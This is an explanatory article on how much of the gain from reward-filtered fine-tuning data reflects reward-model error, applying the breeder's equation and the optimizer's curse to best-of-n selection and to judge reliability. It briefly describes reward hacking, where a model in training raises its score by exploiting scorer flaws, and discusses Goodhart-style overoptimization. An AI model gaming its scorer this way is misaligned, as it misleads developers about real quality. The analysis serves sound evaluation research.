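# How much of the gain from reward-filtered training data is selection on reward model noise

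## What is reward-filtered training data, and what is selection on noise?

Reward-filtered training data is text that a language model writes and an automatic scorer selects for further training. A developer has a model answer the same prompt several times, scores the answers and trains on those with the highest scores. The selected answers will have a higher average score than the full batch. Part of that increase reflects better answers, since a decent scorer gives better answers higher scores more often than not. The rest is selection on noise, which happens because every scorer makes mistakes and the answers it overrates are more likely to be selected.

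Animal breeders have the same problem. A cow's high milk yield may come from good genes or a good year. A breeder who picks the highest yielders selects for both, but only the genes pass to the calves. Quantitative genetics has formulas for how much of the chosen animals' advantage is genetic. The same formulas apply to a batch of scored answers, with the score in place of the milk yield and the answer's real quality in place of the genes.

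*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls the practice "a standard method for training LLM agents", which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes using it on the logical reasoning, coding and agent data for a large general-purpose model.

### One cycle

Suppose the prompt is a request to explain why bread rises. The developer samples five responses from the current model, with enough randomness that they differ. A scorer gives each response a number, and the developer keeps only the response with the highest number. After doing the same for thousands of other prompts, the developer fine-tunes the model on the kept pairs of prompt and response as ordinary training examples. This raises the probability that the model assigns to each word of the kept responses. One pass through sampling,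 scoring, selecting and retraining is a round, and a developer may run several, each starting from the model that the previous one produced.

This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, much as Lambert describes it in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback. The name comes from statistics, where rejection sampling imitates a distribution that is hard to sample directly by drawing from a convenient one and accepting or rejecting each draw. If the developer draws n responses and keeps the top one but does no training afterwards, the procedure is best-of-n sampling, which changes the answer a user gets but not the model. Lambert notes that the fine-tuning version has no canonical implementation and no canonical explanation of why it works so well.

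In some recipes, one model writes the responses and another trains on them. For Meta's Llama 2 chat models, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (*LLAMA 2*, 2023) sampled responses only from the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller versions on the selected ones. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning made four attempts at each query. The developers kept the attempts with correct answers and used them to train a fresh copy from the earlier pre-training checkpoint.

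Reinforcement learning uses the same steps in a different order. Touvron and colleagues describe the difference as one of breadth and depth. Rejection sampling has breadth because it draws many responses per prompt from a fixed model, while their reinforcement learning algorithm had depth because it drew one response at a time from a model updated since the last step. Reinforcement learning and data filtering can overlap, however. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) points out that GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method that compares a group of responses to one prompt, is itself a data filter, because it learns nothing from a prompt whose responses are all right or all wrong.

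### What does the scoring

A reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it returns a single number for a prompt and response instead of predicting the next word. Its training data are pairwise preferences: people see two responses to the same prompt and choose one. Touvron and colleagues collected more than 1.4 million such comparisons. Training then fits the scores to the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in score into a probability of preference:

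$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r is the score. People should be equally likely to prefer either response when the scores are equal, and should prefer the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time when it leads by one point.

A judge, also called a generative reward model, is a language model that compares or grades responses in words, usually following written instructions. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a procedure in which the developers sample n candidates for a request and form every possible pair (28 pairs for eight candidates). A judge compares the candidates and ranks them, and the ranked data go into fine-tuning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which judges generalised better than Bradley-Terry reward models and lowered the risk of reward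 hacking, where a model in training raises its score by exploiting the scorer's flaws.

A verifier checks a response against something outside the scorer's opinion, such as a known answer or a set of software tests, and typically returns only pass or fail. In *Marathoner* (2026), for example, the developers had Kimi K3 attempt tens of thousands of computer tasks, gave an attempt a reward of 1 only if the result passed every unit test, and fine-tuned a smaller model on the 40,820 attempts that passed. A judge can stand in for a verifier. For some of the agent data in *GLM-4.5* (2025), several judge models decided whether an attempt had completed its task, and the developers kept only the attempts judged successful. A pass can also be wrong, if the tests miss a bug or the judges miss a failure.

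### Best per prompt, or best of the pool

The developer also has to decide whether to compare scores within each prompt or across all prompts. Lambert works through an example with five prompts and four responses to each. The average score of the twenty responses is 0.51. Keeping the highest-scoring response to each prompt gives five responses with an average of 0.76. Keeping the five highest-scoring responses overall gives an average of 0.78, but one prompt contributes two responses and another contributes none.

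The extra 0.02 is a different sort of gain, because pool selection changes the mix of prompts as well as the choice of responses. It favours prompts whose responses tend to score high, perhaps because the prompts are easy. The Bradley-Terry formula contains only score differences between two responses to the same prompt, so a reward model that added ten points to every response to some prompt would fit the preference data equally well. The training therefore doesn't determine whether a response scoring 0.7 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 0.6 on another. A developer who ranks the whole pool by such scores is also selecting partly on offsets between prompts that the preference data don't determine.

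Verifiers don't have this problem with offsets, and developers who use them commonly keep everything that passes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which covers scoring the work of coding agents, makes a related distinction based on the number of candidates. Developers with a large pool can use the evaluator as a quality filter and keep every sample above a threshold, but when there are only a few candidates per task, the evaluator has to rank them correctly.

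### True quality, score and error

True quality, q, is how good a response is by the standard the scorer is meant to measure. The score, r, is the number the scorer gives it. The scorer error, e = r − q, is the difference between them once both are on the same scale. This requires a conversion, because a raw reward model score has no natural unit of quality.

Random error changes when the same scorer scores the same response again. A judge that samples its verdict may give an answer 7 out of 10 on one run and 8 on the next. Idiosyncratic error is specific to one response and persists when that response is scored again. A reward model usually returns the same score every time, but that score may be too high because of an accident of wording. Systematic error is tied to a feature that many responses share, such as length or a confident tone.

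Scorers differ in how much of their error is systematic and how much is random. *GLM-5* finds that reward models give lower-variance signals than judges but are easier for a model to exploit through superficial patterns. Roughly, reward models have more systematic error and judges have more random error.

The invented batch below has all three kinds. The scorer overrates long answers and underrates short ones.

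| Response | Length | True quality (q) | Systematic error | Idiosyncratic error | Random error | Score (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | short | 8.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| B | long | 7.0 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.2 | 8.5 |
| C | long | 6.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 6.5 |
| D | short | 5.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 4.5 |
| E | medium | 4.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 3.5 |

Response A is the best, but best-of-five keeps response B because it has the highest score. The scorer's errors cancel across the batch, where quality and score both average 6.0, but not in the response the developer keeps. B's score is 2.5 above the batch average, with 1.0 coming from higher quality and 1.5 from scorer error. In another batch, the winner's error might be zero or negative. Over thousands of prompts, though, the winners' errors will average above zero, because a positive error raises a response's score, and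 so its chance of being selected, just as higher quality does.

What a developer can do about the error depends on its kind. Scoring B many times and averaging would remove 0.2 of its 1.5 points of error, and B would still win. A separately trained reward model would probably not repeat the idiosyncratic 0.8 points, but it might well overrate long answers too. Strictly speaking, systematic error is bias rather than noise, but it inflates the score of the kept data in the same way.

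### Three gains

The selection differential is the average score of the kept data minus the average score of all the responses, 2.5 points in the table. The developer can calculate it from the existing scores. The quality gain is the same difference in true quality, 1.0 point in the table. Estimating it requires human ratings or a gold reward, which is a larger or more trusted scorer that stands in for true quality. The trained model's gain is how much better its new responses are than those of the model before fine-tuning. It depends on how much of the data's advantage fine-tuning passes on, so it can't be calculated from a table of scored responses.

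The measured gain also depends on the comparison. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports an experiment with GLM-4.6, which averaged 0.405 on a set of agent and coding benchmarks before any further training. The average fell to 0.205 after fine-tuning on unfiltered attempts and rose to 0.421 after fine-tuning on filtered ones. Filtering therefore raised the average by 0.216 compared with training on everything, but by only 0.016 compared with no further training. The larger figure is more relevant to what the scorer contributed. Lambert suggests a cleaner control for measuring that contribution, which is to train a second model on responses chosen at random from the same pool and see whether the reward-selected run beats it.

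A filter can also throw away useful material. Slinko and colleagues trained agents to fix software bugs and found that excluding failed attempts raised the share of bugs solved by 2.4%. Keeping the failed attempts but switching off the training signal on steps a judge marked as wrong raised it by 3.7%. Changes of that size are typical of published results on trained models. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) reports a rise from 75.32 to 76.33 on a benchmark average for a recipe that included fine-tuning on samples picked by a reward model. One cannot infer from such a figure how much better the kept samples were.

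Llama 2 shows how easily the higher reward from picking the best-scoring response can be mistaken for the gain from fine-tuning on it. Touvron and colleagues plotted the highest and the median reward among N responses to a prompt, for N from 1 to 100, averaged over their training prompts. The maximum rises with N, while the median stays flat. They wrote that the gap "can be interpreted as the potential gain" of fine-tuning on the best output.

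The gap is a selection differential measured from the median instead of the mean, which makes little difference if the scores are roughly symmetric. It is a reasonable ceiling on how far one round could raise the reward, since a model that imitates its training data perfectly would match the data's average score. Using it to predict how much the answers will improve also requires assuming that the extra reward is all quality and that fine-tuning passes all of it on. The plot can't support either assumption. A random number generator in place of the reward model would produce curves of the same shape. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected maximum is about 1.5 standard deviations above the median for ten samples and 2.5 for a hundred, whatever the scores measure.

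The Llama 2 helpfulness reward model was much better than random scoring. It agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where they had called one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs where they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. The top few of a hundred responses from one model to one prompt are presumably closer to the second kind of pair.

Touvron and colleagues acknowledged this risk, citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They found their reward models' scores well calibrated overall against human ratings, and they saw no signs of divergence when they checked against a second, more general reward model. They also compared successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT, using both their own reward models and GPT-4 as judges. Llama 2-Chat's advantage was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, though the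 latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Selection on noise could explain that drop, but so could the two judges scoring by different criteria. The latest version had also gone through reinforcement learning, so the drop does not measure how much of the gain from filtering was selection on noise.

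## How does a gain in reward score divide into quality and error?

We can't tell from reward scores alone how much of a gain is real, which is why the Llama 2 plot couldn't settle the question. We also need to know the scorer's reliability, a number whose equivalent breeders have long used for livestock. Multiplying the gain by the reliability gives the part due to quality, and the rest is error.

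### The breeder's equation

Suppose a flock of sheep averages 60 kg and a farmer breeds only from rams and ewes that average 70 kg. Their lambs, once grown in the same conditions, won't average 70 kg, because some of the parents' extra weight came from good pasture. The breeder's equation predicts what the lambs will gain:

$$R = h^2 S$$

The selection differential S is how far the chosen parents' average weight lies above the flock's, here 10 kg. The heritability h² is the share of the variance in weight that comes from genetic effects parents pass on. The response R, the rise in the next generation's average, is h² times S. With a heritability of 0.4, the response is 4 kg, so the lambs should average 64 kg.

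The equation's origin is somewhat unclear. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a chapter of Walsh and Lynch's quantitative genetics textbook, finds elements of it in Pearson's 1903 work and credits the animal breeder Jay Lush with popularising it in 1937. Ollivier, in *Jay Lush*, reports that the equation doesn't appear in the original 1937 edition of Lush's *Animal Breeding Plans* and that Lush never used its present name. Later authors often cite Falconer and Mackay's 1996 textbook instead.

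The chapter derives the equation by predicting each animal's breeding value, which is the part of its merit that it passes to its offspring. A farmer can't observe breeding value but can predict it from the animal's weight. The best straight-line prediction is h² times the difference between that weight and the flock average. A ram 10 kg above average has a predicted breeding value of 4 kg. Averaging the predictions over all the chosen parents gives h²S.

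In the breeder's equation, R describes the offspring. When we apply the equation to scored responses, R is the quality gain in the kept data, before any model has trained on it.

### The same equation for scored responses

Let the score be r = q + e, where q is true quality and e is the scorer's error. Suppose q and e are independent and normally distributed, q with mean μ and variance σ_q², and e with mean zero and variance σ_e². The score then also has mean μ.

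The slope of the best line for predicting quality from score is the covariance of q and r divided by the variance of r. Since e is unrelated to q, the covariance is just the variance of q. The variance of r is the sum of the two variances. So the average quality of responses with a given score is

$$E[q \mid r] = \mu + h^2 (r - \mu), \qquad h^2 = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

For normal variables this line is exact at every score. For other distributions it is only the best straight-line approximation.

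The line is shallower than one might expect because a high score usually includes some positive error. When quality and the scorer's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a response that scores 2 points above average could be 2 points better than average with no error. It is about 2.7 times as likely to be 1 point better with an error of +1, because one large deviation is rarer than two moderate ones together. The best estimate of its quality is therefore 1 point above average, half its lead in score.

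If the developer selects by score alone, the kept responses lie on this line on average, and averaging over them gives R = h²S. The remaining (1 − h²)S is scorer error, so the error share is 1 − h². This holds for any such selection rule, including keeping the best of n responses, the top tenth of a pool, or everything above a threshold.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the same identity for reward models. They write X for the gold reward, Z for independent noise and X̂ = X + Z for the score of the reward model that the developer selects on:

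$$E[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = E[X] + (\hat{x} - E[X] - E[Z])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise averages zero, this is the formula above in different notation. Gao and colleagues interpret it to mean that selection effort is divided between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. They call the effect regressional Goodhart, a term from Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of the ways Goodhart's law operates. The proof by Gao and colleagues also holds approximately for noise that isn't normal, if quality is normal and the noise stays within a narrow range. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) starts from the same sum and derives the same ratio of variances.

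In best-of-n, the variances of q and e must be measured among responses to the same prompt, because only those responses compete. An offset that the reward model adds to every response to a prompt therefore doesn't count. Pooling responses across prompts would also include differences in quality between prompts, which would raise the reliability without helping the reward model choose within a prompt. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrite that does best on a small test set. Each rewrite is compared with the same current instruction on the same test items, so the rewrites share part of their measurement error. In the paper's version of the breeder's equation, the reliability includes only the error that differs between the rewrites.

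### Selection intensity and a worked example

The selection differential, S, is in score units, so it grows when scores are more spread out. Breeders divide it by the standard deviation of the score, σ_r, to get the selection intensity, i = S/σ_r. For normally distributed scores, i depends only on the selection rule. For best-of-16, i is 1.77, so the highest-scoring of sixteen samples is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

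When σ_q = σ_e = 1, as before, the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Keeping the best of sixteen raises the average score by 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Reliability is one half, so half of that gain, 1.25, is quality and the other half is error. A scorer with no error would have raised quality by 1.77.

Half the gain in score is therefore error, but the developer loses only 29% of the possible gain in quality (1.25 instead of 1.77). The error share is 1 − h². The loss is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the accuracy of selection, the correlation between score and true quality. Here h² is one half and ρ is its square root, 0.71.

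The two figures differ because noise has two effects. It makes the scorer pick worse responses, which lowers the gain in quality by 0.52 (1.77 − 1.25). It also widens the spread of scores, so the winner's score rises by 0.73 more than it would with a perfect scorer (2.50 − 1.77). Together these make up the 1.25 of error, but only the 0.52 is lost quality.

At a reliability of 0.25, three-quarters of the score gain would be error and half the attainable quality would be lost. At 0.9, about 5% of the attainable quality would be lost and 10% of the gain would be error. Developers need the error share to judge how far to discount a rise in reward, and the quality loss to decide whether to pay for a better scorer. In the example, a perfect scorer would need about six samples to match the quality that the noisy scorer gets from sixteen.

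The table extends the example to other selection rules. Because σ_q is 1, the selection intensity is also what a perfect scorer would gain.

| Selection rule | Selection intensity (i) | Rise in score (S) | Quality gain (R) | Scorer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Best of 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Best of 64 | 2.34 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Top 10% of a large pool | 1.75 | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

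(Rounding accounts for the small mismatch in the third row.)

Best-of-4 selects less strongly than keeping the top quarter of a large pool, although both keep one response in four. Its selection intensity is 1.03, against 1.27 for the pool. Best-of-4 keeps one response from every group, even when all four are poor, whereas pool selection can skip that group and take two from a better one.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is i for best-of-n, is at most √(2 ln n) and approaches that bound as n grows. The bound is a poor estimate of i at ordinary sample sizes. Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, and it gives 2.35 for sixteen.

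### More samples leave the error share unchanged

Increasing n from 4 to 64 samples raises the scorer error in the kept data from 0.73 to 1.66. The quality gain grows by the same factor because i multiplies both, so error still makes up half of the gain in reward score. In this model, that share depends on the scorer and the pool of responses, not on n.

The top of 64 samples owes more points of its lead to scoring error than the top of 4 does, but not a larger proportion. It also follows that every extra sample adds some quality, though less each time, so a developer can't select too hard. Gao and colleagues note that their identity implies the gold reward always rises with the reward model's score. They observed it falling under strong selection, so some assumption behind the identity must have failed in their experiments.

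### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts encountered the same effect in business planning. A firm that estimates the value of several projects and chooses the one with the highest estimate tends to be disappointed. Harrison and March (1984) called the gap between the outcome and the estimate postdecision surprise. Smith and Winkler (2006) called the tendency toward disappointment the optimizer's curse.

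Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their simplest example, in which three projects are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three projects, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten, which are the selection intensities again. Because the projects don't differ in value, reliability is zero and the whole gain is error.

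The disappointment shrinks as the projects become easier to tell apart. If their true values are −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the firm picks the best project 73% of the time. If they are −2, 0 and 2, the average is 0.21 and the firm picks the best project 92% of the time. The original article gave these averages as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. The old figures still circulate, including in Ben-Haim's notes.

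Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that doesn't assume normal distributions. Applied to responses, it compares the highest-scoring response with the one that is truly best. The highest-scoring response has at least as high a score and at most as high a quality, so its overstatement (score minus quality) is at least as large. If the scorer is right on average about each response, the best response's overstatement averages zero, so the highest-scoring response's overstatement must average zero or more. The normal model is needed only to calculate the size of this effect.

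### The error share depends on the scale of the score

If the developer in the worked example halves every score's distance from the average before selecting, the same responses still score highest. The kept data are therefore identical, and their quality is still 1.25 above average. But the rise in score is now also 1.25, so the error share drops from one half to zero. If the developer doubled the distances instead, the score would rise by 5.00 and the error share would be 75%.

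The definition of scorer error requires score and quality to be on the same scale, which can mean either of two things. One is that responses with a true quality of 7 receive an average score of 7, as in r = q + e with independent error. The other is that responses with a score of 7 have an average quality of 7. A noisy scorer can't satisfy both. If it satisfies the first, its highest scores are too high on average, for the reasons just described. If it satisfies the second, it must score the very best responses too low, because it can't reliably identify them.

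Smith and Winkler, quoted in a comment on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, argue that the chooser knows the estimates but not the true values, so the estimates should be right on average given what the chooser can see. Their remedy, described in the post, is to start with a prior distribution for the true values, update it on the estimates with Bayes' rule, and choose by the posterior means. In the normal model, this multiplies each score's distance from the average by h².

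Animal breeders also shrink their estimates. *Dynamical BLUP modeling of reaction norm evolution* shows that substituting the shrunken estimate of each animal's breeding value into a general formula for selection recovers R = h²S. Hu and Tang applied the correction to their instruction rewrites. With a test set of 16 items, the winners' measured advantage was 5.0 percentage points too high on average, and shrinking it by an estimated reliability brought the average within 0.6 points of the true value.

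A scorer that returns the expected quality of a response, given everything the scorer can detect, already has a slope of 1, so the responses it selects are as good on average as their scores. In the worked example, it would still lose the same 29% of attainable quality, because shrinking the scores adds no information about which response is best.

Shrinkage can change the ranking of responses only when reliability varies between them. For example, a score 2.5 points above average in a style where reliability is 0.5 shrinks to 1.25, while a score 2.0 points above average in a style where reliability is 0.8 shrinks to 1.6, so the second response now ranks higher. Shrinkage requires a prior, and both Ben-Haim and commenters on the blog post ask where it should come from. For scored responses, trusted ratings of a random sample could supply it.

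A reward model's scores aren't guaranteed to be on either scale. Bradley-Terry training should push them towards expected quality on responses like those in the training data. Gao and colleagues also rescaled their reward models' scores after the experiments, so that the scores predicted the gold model's preferences as well as possible on a validation set. The rescaling didn't affect which response best-of-n selected, but it changed the size of the gap between reward model score and gold reward. Such a gap therefore can't be read as 1 − h² unless we know how the scores were scaled.

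The quality gain itself has no such ambiguity. The slope of the line is ρσ_q/σ_r on any scale, and multiplying it by S = iσ_r gives

$$R = i\,\rho\,\sigma_q$$

Rescaling the score changes none of the three terms. Breeders use the equivalent formula R = i·h·σ_A, where σ_A is the standard deviation of breeding values. In the worked example, 1.77 × 0.71 × 1 again gives 1.25. If a model's responses to a prompt hardly differ in quality, the last term is small, and selection improves quality little even with a perfect scorer.

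### What the calculation assumes

All of this assumes that average quality rises linearly with score. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* shows that if the relationship is not linear, two groups of parents with the same average can have different offspring averages, so S is no longer enough to predict R. For example, a scorer might separate bad responses from decent ones but fail to separate decent ones from excellent ones. Quality would then rise less with score among the top-scoring responses, which are the ones selected, so a reliability measured over all responses would overstate the quality gain.

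It is also doubtful that error and quality are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses the normal model without this assumption and finds that positive covariance between error and quality lowers the expected quality at a given score. According to the slope formula, this holds when quality varies more than error. The table shows the effect for σ_q = 1 and σ_e = 0.6.

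| Correlation of error with quality | Error share | Attainable quality lost |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0% | 20% |
| 0 | 26% | 14% |
| +0.6 | 35% | 6% |

Of the three scorers, the one with the largest error share also makes the best selections. Its error is positively correlated with quality, so it exaggerates real differences by overrating good responses and underrating bad ones. A negative correlation compresses the differences, as when a judge gives nearly everything a 7. The scorer in the top row, with a slope of 1, has this negative correlation, and it makes the worst selections of the three despite having no error share. A low error share is therefore evidence of a good scorer only if error is independent of quality.

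The assumption of normality matters most in the tails. Houchmandzadeh (2013) warns in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* that the breeder's equation depends strongly on the parents' genotypes being normally distributed, and nobody can observe those genotypes. True quality is just as hard to observe. Suppose that one response in a hundred has a formatting quirk that earns it ten undeserved points. Only 4% of batches of four would contain at least one such response, compared with 47% of batches of 64, so error's share of the gain would rise with batch size n.

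Some evidence supports the normal model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained small reward models on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter gold model and used them to select responses. A formula derived from choosing among independent normal draws with noisy comparisons explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward. However, the formula has a ceiling set by the number of comparisons in the training data, and a model with fixed reliability has no such ceiling. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* compared the normal model's predictions with best-of-n results and found outliers, which it suggests may come from other forms of Goodhart's law.

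Hu and Tang tested the breeder's equation more directly, although their noise came from small test sets and not from a reward model. They split 600 held-out questions into two sets, used one to choose the best rewrite in each group and the other to check the choice, then compared the winner's advantage on the two sets. When they used 16 questions to choose, the winner's advantage on the checking set was between 1% and 51% of its advantage on the choosing set, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and a range of test sizes, the formula for normally distributed effects missed the observed ratio by 0.064 on average. Using the actual distribution of effects reduced this to 0.034.

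The normal formula overstated reliability where the distribution had heavy tails, and Hu and Tang's candidates included occasional catastrophic rewrites. This is probably because a few terrible candidates add a lot to the variance of quality, which raises h², but a scorer that can spot them may be no better at choosing among the good ones. Some gibberish in a batch of responses would make a reward model look more reliable in the same way.

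## How reliable are reward models?

To tell how much of a gain in reward score comes from better responses and how much from reward model error, we need to know the reward model's reliability, which developers rarely publish. They usually publish an agreement rate, which is how often the reward model and a human (or an answer key) prefer the same response of two. A formula can convert this rate into a reliability if the pairs are random. Benchmark pairs usually aren't random, so the error in the resulting estimate can be large.

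### From agreement to reliability

Take two random responses from one model to one prompt. The scorer agrees with true quality if it gives the better response the higher score. When quality and score are normal with correlation ρ, the difference in quality and the difference in score are also normal with correlation ρ. The probability that the two differences have the same sign is

$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{\pi}$$

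The rate of disagreement can be worked out by imagining an arrow that points in a random direction on a flat surface, with two lines through its base that meet at an angle whose cosine is ρ. The arrow's projection onto one line represents the difference in quality between two responses, and its projection onto the other represents the difference in score. These projections have opposite signs for a fraction of directions equal to the angle divided by 180 degrees. At ρ = 0.71 the angle is 45 degrees, so the scorer ranks a quarter of pairs in the wrong order.

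| Agreement on random pairs | Accuracy of selection (ρ) | Reliability (h²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 85% | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The last column assumes, as before, that error is independent of quality. If a scorer ranks 75% of pairs correctly, half of the gain in score is error. At 65%, error makes up 79% of the gain, although selection still captures 45% of the attainable quality.

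### Benchmark pairs are too far apart

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts. In five of the six subject areas, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best reward model in the paper scored 84.1 overall.

That figure doesn't convert into a reliability for best-of-n, partly because there are four responses instead of two. The responses also come from 20 models, and Malik and colleagues produced some of the wrong ones on purpose, for example by telling a model to make subtle factual errors. A developer running best-of-16 needs a scorer that can rank sixteen genuine attempts by the same model, and those attempts probably differ much less from each other.

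Reliability falls when responses are closer in quality, even if the scorer's errors stay the same size, because σ_q² is in the numerator of h². Suppose a scorer agrees with true quality on 85% of benchmark pairs, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.79. If the standard deviation of quality is half as large among one model's samples, reliability drops to 0.49 and agreement to about 75%.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much the accuracy of one judge, GPT-5, depends on which pairs it compares, using 5,000 prompts. Among four responses of similar quality, the judge ordered 67.6% of pairs correctly. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response for each prompt, the figure rose to 88.2%. These rates correspond to reliabilities of 0.28 and 0.87 under the formula.

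Even 0.28 is too high, because the 67.6% excludes ties, and the judge gave both responses the same score in two-thirds of the similar pairs. Landesberg directly computed the correlation between score and reference quality within a prompt and found it was 0.27, which gives 0.07 when squared.

In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, the automated judge also agreed with people less often on comparisons within the same configuration (65.1%) than on comparisons across configurations (75.3%). These rates would convert to reliabilities of 0.21 and 0.51.

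Benchmarks are better at ranking reward models than at measuring their reliability. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses on seven standard tests, and the models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices. This correlation is across reward models, not across responses, so a benchmark could rank all 113 correctly and still overstate the reliability of every one.

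The correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-n results may also be weaker in specialised areas. For counselling dialogue, *PRMB* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.63 for RewardBench 2, compared with 0.70 for a benchmark built for counselling. It scored the best-of-n responses by how similar their wording was to a counsellor's reply, which is a crude measure of quality.

Benchmark scores predict the results of reinforcement learning less well. Malik and colleagues trained a model against 17 reward models, and those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse because they had a different base model from the model being trained. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with training results. *When Errors Can Be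 Beneficial* (2026) attributes the weak link partly to benchmarks counting every wrong ranking equally, although some wrong rankings do no harm in training. Measures that weight errors by harm usually predicted results better, but sometimes still weakly.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges were less accurate at picking a verified response over four to seven flawed alternatives than over one. Accuracy could drop this way even if the judges were no less reliable, because each extra alternative is another chance to overrate a flawed response.

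### Human labels are noisy too

When a reward model is measured by its agreement with human labels, mistakes in the labels make it look less accurate than it is. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for models trained on the labels.

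In the normal model, a perfect scorer would agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other, because only the expert makes errors. If the experts' errors are independent, the correlation between two experts equals the reliability of one. Agreement of 71.4% between experts then implies a reliability of 0.62, and a perfect scorer would agree with a single expert 79% of the time. *ReFigBench* also reports a judge that matched individual annotators more often than they matched each other, 72.4% of the time compared with 59.1%. The comparison is rough because the judge's figure leaves out ties and the annotators' figure may not.

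Correcting for label noise can raise a scorer's estimated reliability substantially. The scorer in the research-report paper reached 65.7% accuracy, which converts to a reliability of 0.22 if we treat the labels as perfect. The corrected reliability would be 0.36 if each label were one expert's choice, or about 0.27 if each pooled three experts. Ignoring label noise makes a scorer look less reliable than it is, and testing it on easy pairs makes it look more reliable, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

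People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response 68.0% of the time. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

Annotators sometimes disagree without any of them making a mistake. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two widely used preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. If people want different things from a response, true quality has to mean something like the average preference of the intended users, and one person's taste then acts as noise in the label.

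### Within a prompt and across prompts

Pooling responses across prompts can make a scorer look better at best-of-n than it is. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in reference quality lay between prompts. This is how the correlation between the judge's scores and reference quality could be 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts.

Landesberg also measured what share of the attainable quality gain each of five judges captured in best-of-4. This share should equal ρ within a prompt if the breeder's formula, R = iρσ_q, holds, so these measurements test the formula.

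| Judge | Correlation over all responses | Correlation within a prompt | Share of attainable gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation predicts the captured share to within six percentage points for every judge, while the overall correlation overestimates it by 11 to 23 points. The formula does well even though these judges give many ties and their scores are far from normally distributed.

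The squared within-prompt correlations range from 0.05 to 0.49. They are reliabilities when scores are on the same scale as quality, but raw judge scores often aren't. When one response's reference score was a point higher than another's, GPT-5 scored it only 0.18 points higher on average. Because GPT-5 compresses differences this way, about 40% of a lead in its raw score is quality. Rescaling the scores to undo the compression lowers that share to 7%.

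These figures may still overstate how well the judges perform, since the four candidates came from models of two sizes given different instructions. In a pilot where all the candidates were samples from one model, the judge captured only 2.2% of the attainable gain despite an overall correlation of 0.70. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so it shows at most that the problem could be worse in ordinary rejection sampling.

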